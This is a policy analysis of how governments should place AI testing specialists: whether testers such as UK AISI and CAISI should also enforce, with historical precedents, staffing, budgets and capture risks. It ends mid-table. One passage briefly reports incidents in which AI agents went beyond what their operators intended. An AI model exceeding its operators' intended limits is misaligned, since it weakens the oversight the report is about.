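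In a company with two divisions, each division's manager knows his own local conditions and wants his decision both to suit them and to match the other division's decision. Headquarters cares about both divisions equally but knows only what the managers say, and nobody can check their claims. The company can let each manager decide for his own division or let headquarters decide for both.

Letting managers decide for themselves can be better than centralising, even when coordination is extremely important, because who decides affects how honest the managers are. If headquarters decides, each manager exaggerates his local conditions to pull the common decision his way, and he exaggerates more as coordination becomes more important. If the managers decide, a greater need to coordinate makes them more honest with each other, because each suffers if the other guesses wrongly.

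The main condition for centralising has two parts. The managers must care much more about their own division than about the other, and coordination must matter enough. In the model, each division's loss is the squared gap between its decision and its local conditions, plus δ times the squared gap between the two decisions. So δ measures how costly it is for the divisions to differ. For two divisions with equally uncertain conditions, the formulas give these thresholds:

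| Weight a manager puts on his own division | Headquarters should decide if |
|---|---|
| 100% | δ is above about 0.19 |
| 75% | δ is above about 0.4 |
| 61% or less | Never |

(A manager who cared equally about both divisions would put a weight of 50% on his own.)

Regulators probably belong near the top of this table, because each usually has a legal duty to protect its own patients, savers or passengers. Differences between them could also force a developer to run two incompatible tests, or lead one regulator to accept a safeguard that another had found useless. These are reasons to let one body set the common test for, say, whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. They are weaker for questions such as how much error a hospital can tolerate, where local conditions matter much more than consistency between regulators.

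A government could also have a lead regulator with most of the AI specialists, instead of creating a new headquarters. In the model, the equivalent is a company that lets one division decide for both. This is best if that division has more private information than the other, the managers aren't very biased and coordination matters enough.

The model is about who decides, so it doesn't show where a government's specialists should work. Six regulators can get the same test results from a pool that only advises and still reach six different decisions. The model also leaves out evidence that others can check, such as a repeatable test result. Such evidence would make centralising the test safer than the table implies.

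### How governments share their AI specialists

The US General Services Administration's *AI Guide for Government* advises agencies to embed AI staff in the teams that carry out the agency's mission, and to have a central technical group supply them with computing, tools and common standards. The guide is about building and using AI systems, where knowing the agency's work matters a great deal. For example, a benefits office that wants software to sort claims needs someone who understands claims. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities depends less on this knowledge, because much of the testing is the same whichever agency requests it.

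Every large federal agency also has a chief AI officer. The White House budget office told agencies to appoint them in March 2024, and the Trump administration kept the post when it replaced the guidance in April 2025. The officers coordinate their agency's use of AI and meet in a cross-government council. They can also waive the minimum safeguards for a particular high-impact use of AI, but must report the waiver to the budget office. This power covers only the agency's own systems and gives the officers no authority over developers such as OpenAI.

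A chief AI officer with a few staff resembles the central office in a hybrid arrangement. Agencies may give the title to someone who already has another job, such as chief information officer, and who may have little time to review others' work. There seems to be no published comparison of agencies with and without a full-time specialist in the post, so the effect on decisions is unknown.

Britain left most AI regulation to existing regulators and planned "central functions" to support them. A white paper in March 2023 proposed a central team to monitor AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones and check whether the regulators' approach was working. The technology ministry said in February 2024 that it had started building the team, and it offered regulators £10 million to improve their skills. A House of Commons committee judged that sum insufficient a few months later. The ministry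 where the team was being built no longer exists.

Britain's regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct had already started to coordinate by themselves through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They share research and work on joint projects, but each keeps its own staff and makes its own decisions. In April 2024 the forum opened a one-year pilot in which companies with a new digital or AI product could put a question to all four regulators at once. This reduces the risk of conflicting advice without moving any specialists. The forum can't overrule any of the regulators, so in Alonso and colleagues' terms it relies on them caring about each other's aims.

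France has the clearest example of pooling. In 2020 it created PEReN, a service attached to the economy ministry, whose roughly 20 staff, mostly data scientists, help several ministries and independent authorities regulate digital platforms. PEReN might analyse a platform's algorithm for the competition authority and then build a data-collection tool for the media regulator. It has no power to punish a company, and the authority that asked for help decides what to do with the results. PEReN also belongs to INESIA, the French network for evaluating AI, so the same people can work on general-purpose models and on particular regulators' cases.

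In September 2025 the French government proposed that PEReN and the national cybersecurity agency should give technical support to the many authorities that will enforce the AI Act in France. PEReN's twenty people can help a handful of regulators with occasional investigations, but might struggle if a dozen authorities asked for help in the same month. PEReN's output so far shows that regulators use it, but not how often its findings changed their decisions.

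Germany plans a lead regulator with a shared team. A bill that the cabinet approved in February 2026 would give most supervision under the AI Act to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Sector authorities, such as the financial regulator, would keep their role. A coordination and competence centre inside the Network Agency would advise them and help them interpret the Act consistently. The centre is too new to evaluate. Being inside a regulator may give it an advantage over PEReN, because specialists who also work on the agency's own cases will know what evidence an enforcement decision needs. But other authorities might suspect that the agency puts its own cases first.

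Both PEReN and the German centre are designed mainly to help authorities that ask, but the FCC's economists see every proposed rule before its release, whether or not a bureau thinks it needs them. A regulator that doesn't realise a case depends on how an AI system behaves won't ask the pool for help. One remedy would be to let the pool see a list of each regulator's pending cases and choose which to comment on.

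## Should the body that tests AI models also enforce the rules?

When a pool of testers serves several regulators, the testers report what a model did and a regulator decides how to respond. One body can also do both jobs, like the EU AI Office, which can examine a model and act against its developer. UK AISI and CAISI test models, but no British or American regulator can keep those models off the market. Some MPs and members of Congress want to give someone that power, but they disagree about whether the testers should have it.

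### Why keep the two apart

Developers may show more to testers who can't punish them. By May 2026 every major American developer had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, although no law required it. A company would be more reluctant to hand over a version with weakened safeguards if the result could block the model's release.

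Suppose a developer suspects that its model has a serious flaw. If it hides the flaw, there is a 30% chance that attackers will find it after release and cost the company £100 million, an expected loss of £30 million. Showing the flaw to testers and repairing it costs £10 million, so the company does better to show it. If the testers can also delay the release, and the delay costs another £25 million, showing the flaw costs £35 million and the company does better to hide it. A £50 million fine for hiding flaws, with a one-in-five chance of detection, would raise the expected cost of hiding to £40 million, and the company would again do better to show the flaw.

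These figures are hypothetical, but they show that the argument from trust is strongest when a regulator is unlikely to notice what a developer holds back. How likely the regulator is to notice depends largely on whether it has people who know what to ask for.

Enforcement can also change what testers study. A regulator needs evidence that will survive an appeal, so its staff have a reason to prefer established tests to new ones, even though governments most need to hear about models' new abilities. Testers would also embarrass their own regulator if they found a serious flaw in a model it had already allowed onto the market.

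Bodies that test AI models may need supervision too. In September 2026, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) about several incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had reported the incidents. UK AISI's cases apparently arose in its own work, so if it were also the regulator, it would have to investigate itself.

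Another argument against giving testers enforcement powers is that voters can remove a minister but not a specialist. This is a good reason not to let testers set the limit on acceptable risk, but a weaker reason not to let them enforce a limit that ministers or Parliament have already set.

### Why put them together

If UK AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees, the developer can release it anyway. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to make the model safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and British testers have no power to extend it.

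Outside evaluators may also depend on developers for permission to publish. On the same day, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The transcript doesn't give Anthropic's reasons, and some of the material may have been commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. A regulator with its own experts could have judged for itself whether the material was sensitive or dangerous.

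A regulator without testers can order a developer to hand over its logs but may not understand them. If it borrows testers from another body, that body decides which models to test first. The regulator's lawyers may then have to defend a test that none of their colleagues ran.

Having two bodies also makes it hard to decide how much the testers should tell the regulator. If they pass on everything, developers have nearly as much to fear from them as from the regulator. But if they keep some findings confidential to preserve developers' trust, the regulator may clear a model that other officials know is dangerous. A law that separates the two jobs would need to specify which findings the testers must pass on, and how quickly.

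An article in Just Security, an American law and policy forum, proposes letting a federal regulator both test a model before its release and pause the release, but not interfere while the developer is training and refining it. The article compares this to stress tests for banks. Researchers would be free to experiment, but the regulator would have had no authority over the summer's incidents, which happened while developers were still testing.

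### Three plans for Britain

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of 11 MPs, favours separating testing from enforcement in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026). The report praises UK AISI but lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to see a model, verify a developer's claims or stop a release. It points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

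The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, UK AISI would give them technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the resulting rules. The regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service already in use. A material change to a model would trigger a new assessment.

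This division deals well with the democratic argument, because the judgement about acceptable risk stays with people whom Parliament can question. It does less to preserve developers' trust, because a company would know that evidence from UK AISI could lead to a ban, even if another body signed the order. But the committee also wants statutory access to models, so testing would depend less on companies' goodwill. The main benefit of separating the two roles would be to protect the testers' judgement from the pressures of enforcement.

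The regulator might not get the evidence it needs from UK AISI, which now belongs to the office that supports the Prime Minister. A prime minister who wanted to spare a company could tell the institute to test something else. The regulator's power to demand independent checks would partly protect it, provided it employed enough specialists to recognise a poor check.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (September 2024) argued that UK AISI should have a legal basis and operational freedom but never become a regulator. It warned that enforcing rules would make the institute lose its standing as a trusted technical body and damage its relationship with industry. Its model was the National Data Guardian, who has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner holds the regulatory powers. It also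 mentioned the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that was meant to become independent but never did.

Under this plan, UK AISI would develop tests and standards and leave most routine assessments to developers and outside firms. It would also report publicly on whether companies kept their safety commitments. Ministers could use its evidence to impose penalties until Parliament decided whether to create a regulator. But publicly reporting that a company has broken a commitment is itself a kind of punishment, and it might make the company more guarded even if UK AISI never fined anyone.

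The paper lists Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and policy directors from Microsoft and Meta as contributors, though it says they don't necessarily endorse every point. Part of its argument is also out of date. It considered strict regulation unjustified in 2024 because models then posed limited cyber and biological risks. That is hard to say of models that have since broken into real networks. But its point about trust doesn't depend on how dangerous models are.

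ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, would give UK AISI the powers itself. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the institute becomes an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- Data centres would need one above 10^17 operations per second.
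- Companies would need one to build an application on a licensed model, with automatic approval if it added no significant new abilities.

The second threshold is very low for a body that would also have to test models. A data centre running at exactly that speed would take about three years to reach the first threshold. Roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips would exceed that speed, going by their rated peak. The regulator could spend much of its time on firms that will never train an advanced model, unless it raised the second threshold.

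An AI Security Board would set the limits and could order a shutdown, with advice from a group of scientists. So even ControlAI's combined regulator separates scientific advice from the final decision. The plans differ most over who decides what risk is acceptable:

| Plan | Who examines models | Who sets the limits | Who can act against a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | UK AISI and independent evaluators | Ministers | A new regulator |
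| Tony Blair Institute | Mostly outside assessors, using standards from UK AISI | Departments, regulators and expert bodies, for technical limits | Ministers at first, perhaps a regulator later |
| ControlAI | UK AISI | The regulator's board | The regulator |

ControlAI supports its plan by citing the government's earlier promise to make UK AISI a statutory body. But Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) describes a more modest promise to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. The government separately promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. The institute could therefore have become a statutory body without any power over companies.

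In September, the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further than the business committee in one respect by calling for a single AI regulator that would set policy as well as monitor and enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). This would suit people who want one body to be responsible, but it would move decisions about acceptable risk further from ministers.

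The government had not formally replied to the business committee by early December. It normally has two months, so a reply would be due in mid-January 2027. Ministers have not publicly committed to an approach. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan told Reuters in August that he would look at compulsory testing if voluntary access stopped working. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration.

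Burnham's answers on 30 November are the closest thing to a reply. Byrne welcomed his principles as close to the committee's, and they are close on independent checking. Burnham wants outside experts to verify that developers are managing risks, perhaps from inside the companies. He also said that people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong. But his principles don't specify who would have the legal power to intervene, and they don't include a new regulator. According to 10 Downing Street, he is offering UK AISI's expertise to companies and other countries. That offer fits a voluntary service at least as well as a regulator's laboratory.

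### American bills and a new home for CAISI

Americans debate which agency should test models as much as whether tests should be compulsory. The Commerce Department created CAISI by an administrative decision, so a later secretary could close it the same way unless Congress establishes it by statute.

The American AI Security Act would leave CAISI where it is and come close to combining testing and enforcement in the NSA. The NSA has classified knowledge of attackers and would take cyber dangers seriously. But it also conducts cyber operations, so developers, especially those with foreign customers, might worry that those operations would exploit any flaw it found.

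The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) is also before Congress, while the Great American AI Act is still a draft. None of the three had become law by early December 2026. The House bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first.

Senators have considered giving AI oversight to other bodies since before CAISI had its present name. In April 2024 a group led by Mitt Romney listed four options: a body drawn from several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and an entirely new agency. That December Romney and his colleagues introduced a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed a few weeks later. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who released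 a model without taking part. That bill has not become law either.

The Energy Department has large computers, laboratories cleared for secret work and scientists who understand nuclear weapons. It also promotes AI, and since November 2025 its laboratories have been building a national AI platform for scientific research with help from technology companies. An office there that ran compulsory tests of AI models would report to a secretary whose department wants to partner with some of the companies being tested.

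The main reason to leave CAISI in NIST is that companies trust NIST's measurements partly because it isn't their regulator. But NIST can have legal powers without becoming an enforcer. Under a 2002 law that followed the collapse of the World Trade Center, it can compel people to provide evidence about a fatal building failure, and nobody can use its report in a lawsuit for damages. Congress could give CAISI similar power to demand models and test logs, and leave penalties to another agency. The Commerce Department already has a bureau that enforces export controls, but those controls are poorly suited to dealing with a model that is dangerous within the United States.

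### When the testers run out of time

Making a test compulsory doesn't ensure that anybody completes it. CAISI and its predecessor finished just over 40 evaluations, or about two a month, from August 2024, when they made their first agreements with developers, to May 2026. Not all of the evaluations were of unreleased models. On 22 September 2026 alone, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models.

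Suppose a government has three testing teams and a proper examination takes one team 20 days. If developers submit twelve new or substantially changed models at once, the teams can finish nine of them in 60 days. The American AI Security Act would allow at most 60 days, so the other three models could go on sale without a completed test, and their developers would have broken no rule. Developers could make this more likely by submitting many models together.

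A law could instead keep a model off the market until the testers finish, as American law has done with new drugs since 1962. Companies would then have a reason to provide what the testers need, and perhaps to pay for more testers. But safe models would be delayed too, including some that would help defend networks, and ministers would face strong pressure to grant exemptions. A reasonable compromise might be to let the testers extend the deadline for a model that has failed an early test, and allow the others to be released when the deadline passes.

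Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest using private firms to increase testing capacity without making UK AISI much larger. UK AISI would help set the requirements for these firms, and Britain's national accreditation body would certify those that met them. They propose this mainly for government purchasing and critical infrastructure, and UK AISI would need a wider mandate. Its staff would be free to work on the hardest cases, but firms paid by developers would be less independent than civil servants.

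### NASA after Columbia

Other industries have separated technical judgement from other kinds of authority, usually after something went badly wrong. In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not try to get them.

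The investigators found that the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and costs could also approve exceptions to its safety requirements. NASA had created a central safety office after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, but the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work it received. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority funded directly by headquarters. It would control the technical requirements, approve any exceptions, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

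NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, who gave named engineers the power to decide technical questions. By 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had routed most of this power through the directors of NASA's field centres. The engineers still didn't report to the programme manager, but the centres depended on programmes for work, so the engineers were less independent than the Columbia accident investigators had recommended.

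In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because more foam might break off. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. The flight succeeded. Unlike the engineers' concerns in 2003, their dissent had reached the top of the agency, and everyone knew that Griffin had accepted the risk.

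The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* without losing a crew. This is weak evidence for the new arrangement, because the shuttle had flown 87 successful missions in a row under the old one between *Challenger* and *Columbia*, and because NASA had also redesigned the fuel tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit.

The *Columbia* case offers little support for the view that AI testers should have no powers. The investigators wanted engineers to have more power to make decisions and to be separate from people with a launch date to meet. The equivalent for UK AISI would be to separate it from the AI Taskforce, which promotes growth from the same office, and to require someone senior to sign any decision to overrule it.

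### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. By the early 1970s this dual role was hard to defend. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 on reactors' emergency cooling systems revealed that experts at the commission's own laboratories had doubts about the safety rules, and that their superiors had played down those doubts. The laboratories depended on funding from the part of the commission that was developing new reactors.

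In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, separating regulation from promotion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a research agency that soon became part of the new Energy Department took over promotion and the laboratories. Congress kept technical expertise inside the regulator by giving it its own research office, so that it could check the industry's claims.

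The reform worked slowly. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator. Most of the regulator's staff had come from its predecessor and brought their habits with them. The regulator became much stricter after the accident.

More recently, critics have complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is too strict. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission so as not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. A regulator can therefore become less cautious even if it remains separate from the agency that promotes the industry.

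This history supports combining AI testing and enforcement more than separating them, provided that the body doing either job does not also promote the industry. It is also a reason for caution about putting AI tests in the Energy Department, which inherited the old commission's promotional role. The EU AI Office has a milder form of the same conflict because it regulates and promotes AI in one directorate.

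### Accident investigators and the aviation regulator

Aviation has the strongest precedent for testers without enforcement powers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, began in 1967 as part of the Transportation Department, which also contained the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. An investigator who blamed a crash on lax regulation was therefore criticising another part of the same department. Congress made the NTSB fully independent from 1975.

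The DC-10 airliner shows that investigators can identify a danger correctly and still be unable to prevent the next accident. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Canada, and the pilots managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor but had no power to require them. The FAA could have made repairs compulsory, but it let the manufacturer handle the door through voluntary notices to airlines. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

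Independence didn't give the NTSB that power either. But since the 1974 law, the Transportation Secretary has had to answer its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. Action can still be slow. After a fuel tank exploded on a Boeing 747 in 1996, the NTSB asked for systems that make the vapour in fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA took almost 12 years to require them on many airliners, partly because of the cost.

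The separation did remove the original conflict of interest. In 2025, for example, the NTSB named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing cause of a panel blowing out of a Boeing 737 in flight. A combined agency would have found it much harder to write that about itself.

The NTSB can inspect wreckage and demand documents by law, although it also relies on manufacturers' engineers to help interpret them. Its accident reports, like NIST's reports on buildings, can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Accident investigators have compulsory access without being regulators, so AI testers don't have to choose between voluntary access and becoming a regulator, though people sometimes argue as if they do.

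Aviation also offers direct evidence that people tell more to a body that can't punish them. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses, but many distrusted a system run by the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year and has since received more than two million. It removes names before anyone else sees them. The FAA also agreed not to penalise people for most unintentional violations that they report promptly, so NASA's independence explains only part of the success.

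These reporters are individuals who made a mistake or saw one, whereas an AI developer with a product to sell has more reason to be selective about what it reports. The scheme would transfer best to near misses during testing, which the business committee wants developers to report. UK AISI could receive the reports and publish the lessons, and the regulator could promise leniency for honest mistakes that a company discloses within days. Developers' employees could use the same channel, giving the institute some way to check what their employers had left out.

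## Which placements can recruit specialists and protect their independence?

Most AI testers could earn far more at the companies whose models they examine. A government's ability to hire them anyway depends more on which organisation hosts them than on whom they report to. The host sets their pay and contracts, determines how quickly they can be hired, and pays for their computers.

### What the host controls

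The ceiling on ordinary federal pay probably isn't the main reason CAISI is so much smaller than UK AISI. The top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington is $195,200 a year, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered up to about £145,000 (about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound), part of it as a technical allowance on top of a civil service salary. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the federal maximum, which NIST can do through special scientific posts or by hiring outside the normal civil service.

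Quick hiring often comes with short contracts. Sitaraman and Eyre's 2023 proposal for a federal AI service describes an exemption called Schedule A, which the US Digital Service used to avoid the slow competitive process for hiring civil servants. It allowed two-year terms with one extension, for a maximum of four years. White House science director Michael Kratsios wants something similar for CAISI. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he told a House committee in July 2026 that testers could easily earn more in the private sector and that the centre should recruit them for "tours of duty". If everyone left after four years, a team would have to replace a quarter of its members every year. Gailmard and Patty's model also suggests that people who expect to leave soon won't bother to learn things that are useful only in government.

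The host institution's citizenship and clearance rules limit whom a team can hire. Most permanent US federal posts are open only to citizens, and the European Commission normally hires only EU citizens. A team inside an intelligence agency such as the NSA would need top-secret clearance for nearly everyone. Clearance can take months and is harder to get for people with close ties abroad. Such a team would learn more about attackers but would have far fewer candidates.

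Computing can cost more than staff. The Institute for Progress would give it only a small share of CAISI's budget, but the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computers, at a setup cost of $155–275 million. That is 10 to 18 times what CAISI had available to spend in 2026. With such computers, testers could hold their own copy of a dangerous model, if its developer agreed, instead of running it on the company's servers. The Energy Department already has such computers, which is the best practical argument for putting testers there.

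Dismissal rules matter most for new recruits. American civil servants have few rights of appeal during probation, which covers their first year or two, so they are much easier to remove than longer-serving colleagues. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* reports that about a quarter of the federal job listings for AI specialists dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people hired were therefore still on probation when the administration began its mass dismissals in February 2025.

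### Why the budget figures differ

Funding figures for CAISI differ because some include a loan. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* announced that Congress gave CAISI's predecessor $10 million for 2024, and FedScoop reports the same amount for each of the next two years. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) reports another $10 million from a federal fund for improving government computing. The Institute for Progress treats this as a loan spread over 2025 and 2026, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million a year.

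Both figures are right, but the lower one is a better guide to future funding. The loan covers the budget years up to September 2026, after which CAISI's funding falls back to about $10 million unless Congress agrees to an increase. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic's Mythos showed how well AI models could attack networks.

A Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint in September 2026 puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million ($88 million). That is about six times CAISI's funding counting the loan and nearly nine times without it, close to the ratios that Transformer and the Associated Press give. The column also mentions £240 million that the institute received in 2025. That sum must cover several years, so comparing it with CAISI's annual $10 million would inflate the ratio to more than thirty.

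The Institute for Progress also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to AI testing as Britain does. This looks too high. Britain's government spends roughly £1.35 trillion a year and the American federal government about $7 trillion, so the equivalent would be about $340 million. The higher figure may come from counting only British departmental budgets, which leave out pensions, most benefits and debt interest.

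| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Part of the Commission's general budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Fewer than a third of UK AISI's total staff | About 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety |
| Top of ordinary pay | About £145,000 | $195,200, with exceptions for some senior posts | Set by grades common to all EU institutions |
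| Contracts | Civil service posts, fixed terms, loans and secondments | Federal posts, some for fixed terms, and loans from other employers | Permanent officials, and contract staff who can usually stay for at most six years |

The staff figures aren't strictly comparable, since some of the 40 people in Brussels may be lawyers or policy officials. EU salaries are exempt from national income tax, so a lower salary in Brussels can be worth as much as a higher one in London.

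The Institute for Progress estimates that a CAISI employee at the top of the ordinary pay scale costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other costs. After adding the institute's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33, including support staff. The institute thinks CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it, which would pay for about 185 people. Moving a staff of 22 into the White House might make officials listen to them more, but it would not increase their number.

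### Where officials go afterwards

A specialist who hopes to work for a developer later may treat it gently now. The most relevant study so far, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026), covers 27 former chief AI officers and finds that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the job doesn't usually turn career officials into company employees. But the finding would also fit officers who came from industry and returned to it, so it doesn't show that few joined companies.

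A group of 27 is also small. If it were a random sample and half had taken a certain path, the true share among all such officers could be from about 31% to 69%. If one in ten had gone to AI developers, that would be two or three people, too few to show what sort of official moves to them.

Chief AI officers also do a different job from testers. They manage their own agency's use of AI, and FedScoop's list shows that many also run its data or technology. Developers want to sell to these officers but want to hire people who know how to break a model's safeguards, so the study probably understates how often testers will get job offers.

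The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, has counted more than 100 senior officials from the Biden administration who went on to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. We can't tell whether this is a high rate without knowing the total number of senior officials. Political appointees also have to find new jobs when the presidency changes hands. The count shows that AI companies value people with government experience, but it provides little evidence about whether those people favoured the companies while in office.

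### How companies can win over their examiners

Regulatory capture is a process in which an interest group bends public action towards its private goals. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes three forms. Material capture works through money and jobs. Cultural capture occurs when officials sympathise with a company because they see its staff as people like themselves, defer to their status or value their friendship. Information capture occurs when officials depend on a company for facts, and the company overwhelms them with detail or shows them only what suits it.

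UK AISI seems to lean towards strictness, even though hiring some of its staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appears to expose it to cultural capture. People who take a pay cut to test models for a government are probably more worried about AI than most of their former colleagues. According to a Mint columnist, staff privately talk about their concerns and many want more government intervention, though this is an impression and not a survey result.

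Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes regulators more lenient. Some studies cited by von Knebel find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness is a sign of competence. Other evidence shows that commissioners who later joined the industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. Both findings can be true if officials build a reputation for toughness early in their terms and do favours near the end. The short terms that help with recruitment may therefore increase this risk, since the final year is half of a two-year term but only a sixth of a six-year contract. However, testers have less room for favours than commissioners because another team can repeat their tests, which isn't possible with a commissioner's vote.

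Developers have more influence over UK AISI and CAISI through control of model access than through job offers. A company that dislikes a report can withhold its next model, and an institute with no models to test soon loses its purpose. Nobody has shown that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for this reason, but a cautious director might soften a report to avoid losing access.

Poor funding makes this worse. Von Knebel argues that regulators with too few staff rely more on companies for information and people, and find it harder to check what companies tell them. To help CAISI, the Institute for Progress wants Congress to create a foundation through which companies and charities could support parts of NIST, including CAISI's fellowships and partnerships. This carries the same danger, because if AI developers paid for the fellowships, they would be funding part of the training of the people who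 later test their models.

Companies can also gain influence when governments choose outside advisers. When the EU set up an expert group to write ethical guidelines for AI in 2018, only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and one member complained of the group's "extreme industrial weight". The final guidelines left out the red lines some members wanted for autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

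### The conflict-of-interest rules in force

American rules are strictest while an official is in post. Criminal law bars federal employees from working on a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. Ethics rules normally bar new employees from cases involving their former employer for a year. After leaving, officials may never represent a company before the government in a specific case they personally worked on, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year. But a government tester can join a developer the day after leaving and advise it behind the scenes.

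For up to two years after leaving, depending on their rank, British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job. For most ranks, their own department decides, and it can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. These rules rest on employment terms and official guidance rather than statute, so the government can do little if someone ignores them.

EU officials must notify the Commission of any new job they take within two years of leaving. The Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions, and it normally bars senior officials from lobbying former colleagues for a year. The AI Act requires members of the Scientific Panel to be independent of AI developers.

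All these rules apply across a whole civil service, so a government can't escape them or tighten them much by moving its testers from a ministry to a central unit. A regulator or a new statutory body can more easily have its own rules.

### Do strict rules keep out the best people?

Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so most people who have done this work have worked for one of them, and many own its shares. A ban on hiring anyone with recent ties to a developer would exclude much of the field. As von Knebel points out, a waiting period after government service also deters good candidates, because it limits the jobs they can take next.

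Evidence from drug regulation partly supports the objection. In 2006, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that excluding FDA advisory committee members with financial ties would not have changed the majority's verdict at any meeting they analysed. But these committees usually have a dozen or so voters, who can outvote one biased colleague, whereas perhaps two or three people examine an AI model, and one of them may write the report.

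Governments can hire specialists from AI developers and keep them off cases involving their former employers. If a team has twelve testers, three from each of four developers, nine can still test any one developer's model. The team loses the three testers who know that developer's systems best, but they could still explain to their colleagues how the systems work, as long as they didn't choose the tests or write the conclusions.

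Shares are harder to deal with, because employees of a private company often can't sell them when they want to. Waiting periods are easier, since a government can pay departing staff while they wait. Six months' salary at the top of the American pay scale is about $98,000. If eight people a year left a 33-person CAISI, paying all of them to wait would cost about $780,000, or 5% of a $15 million budget. That seems affordable, although CAISI could hire two more people for the same money.

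How much bias a government should tolerate depends on the alternative. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguish strong capture, which makes regulation worse than having none, from weak capture, which makes it worse than it could be but still useful. A slightly lenient tester is probably a case of weak capture, because ministers usually learn more from a lenient test than from no test. It would become strong capture if the tester's report gave ministers false confidence in a model they would otherwise have treated with caution.

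### How politicians can control specialists

Conflict-of-interest rules don't protect specialists from their own government. Collin Burns had presumably satisfied the ethics rules on his past at Anthropic when the White House removed him as CAISI's director, reportedly because of that past. Legal protection against politicians takes other forms, and some placements usually have much more of it than others:

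| Placement | Protection for the head | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|
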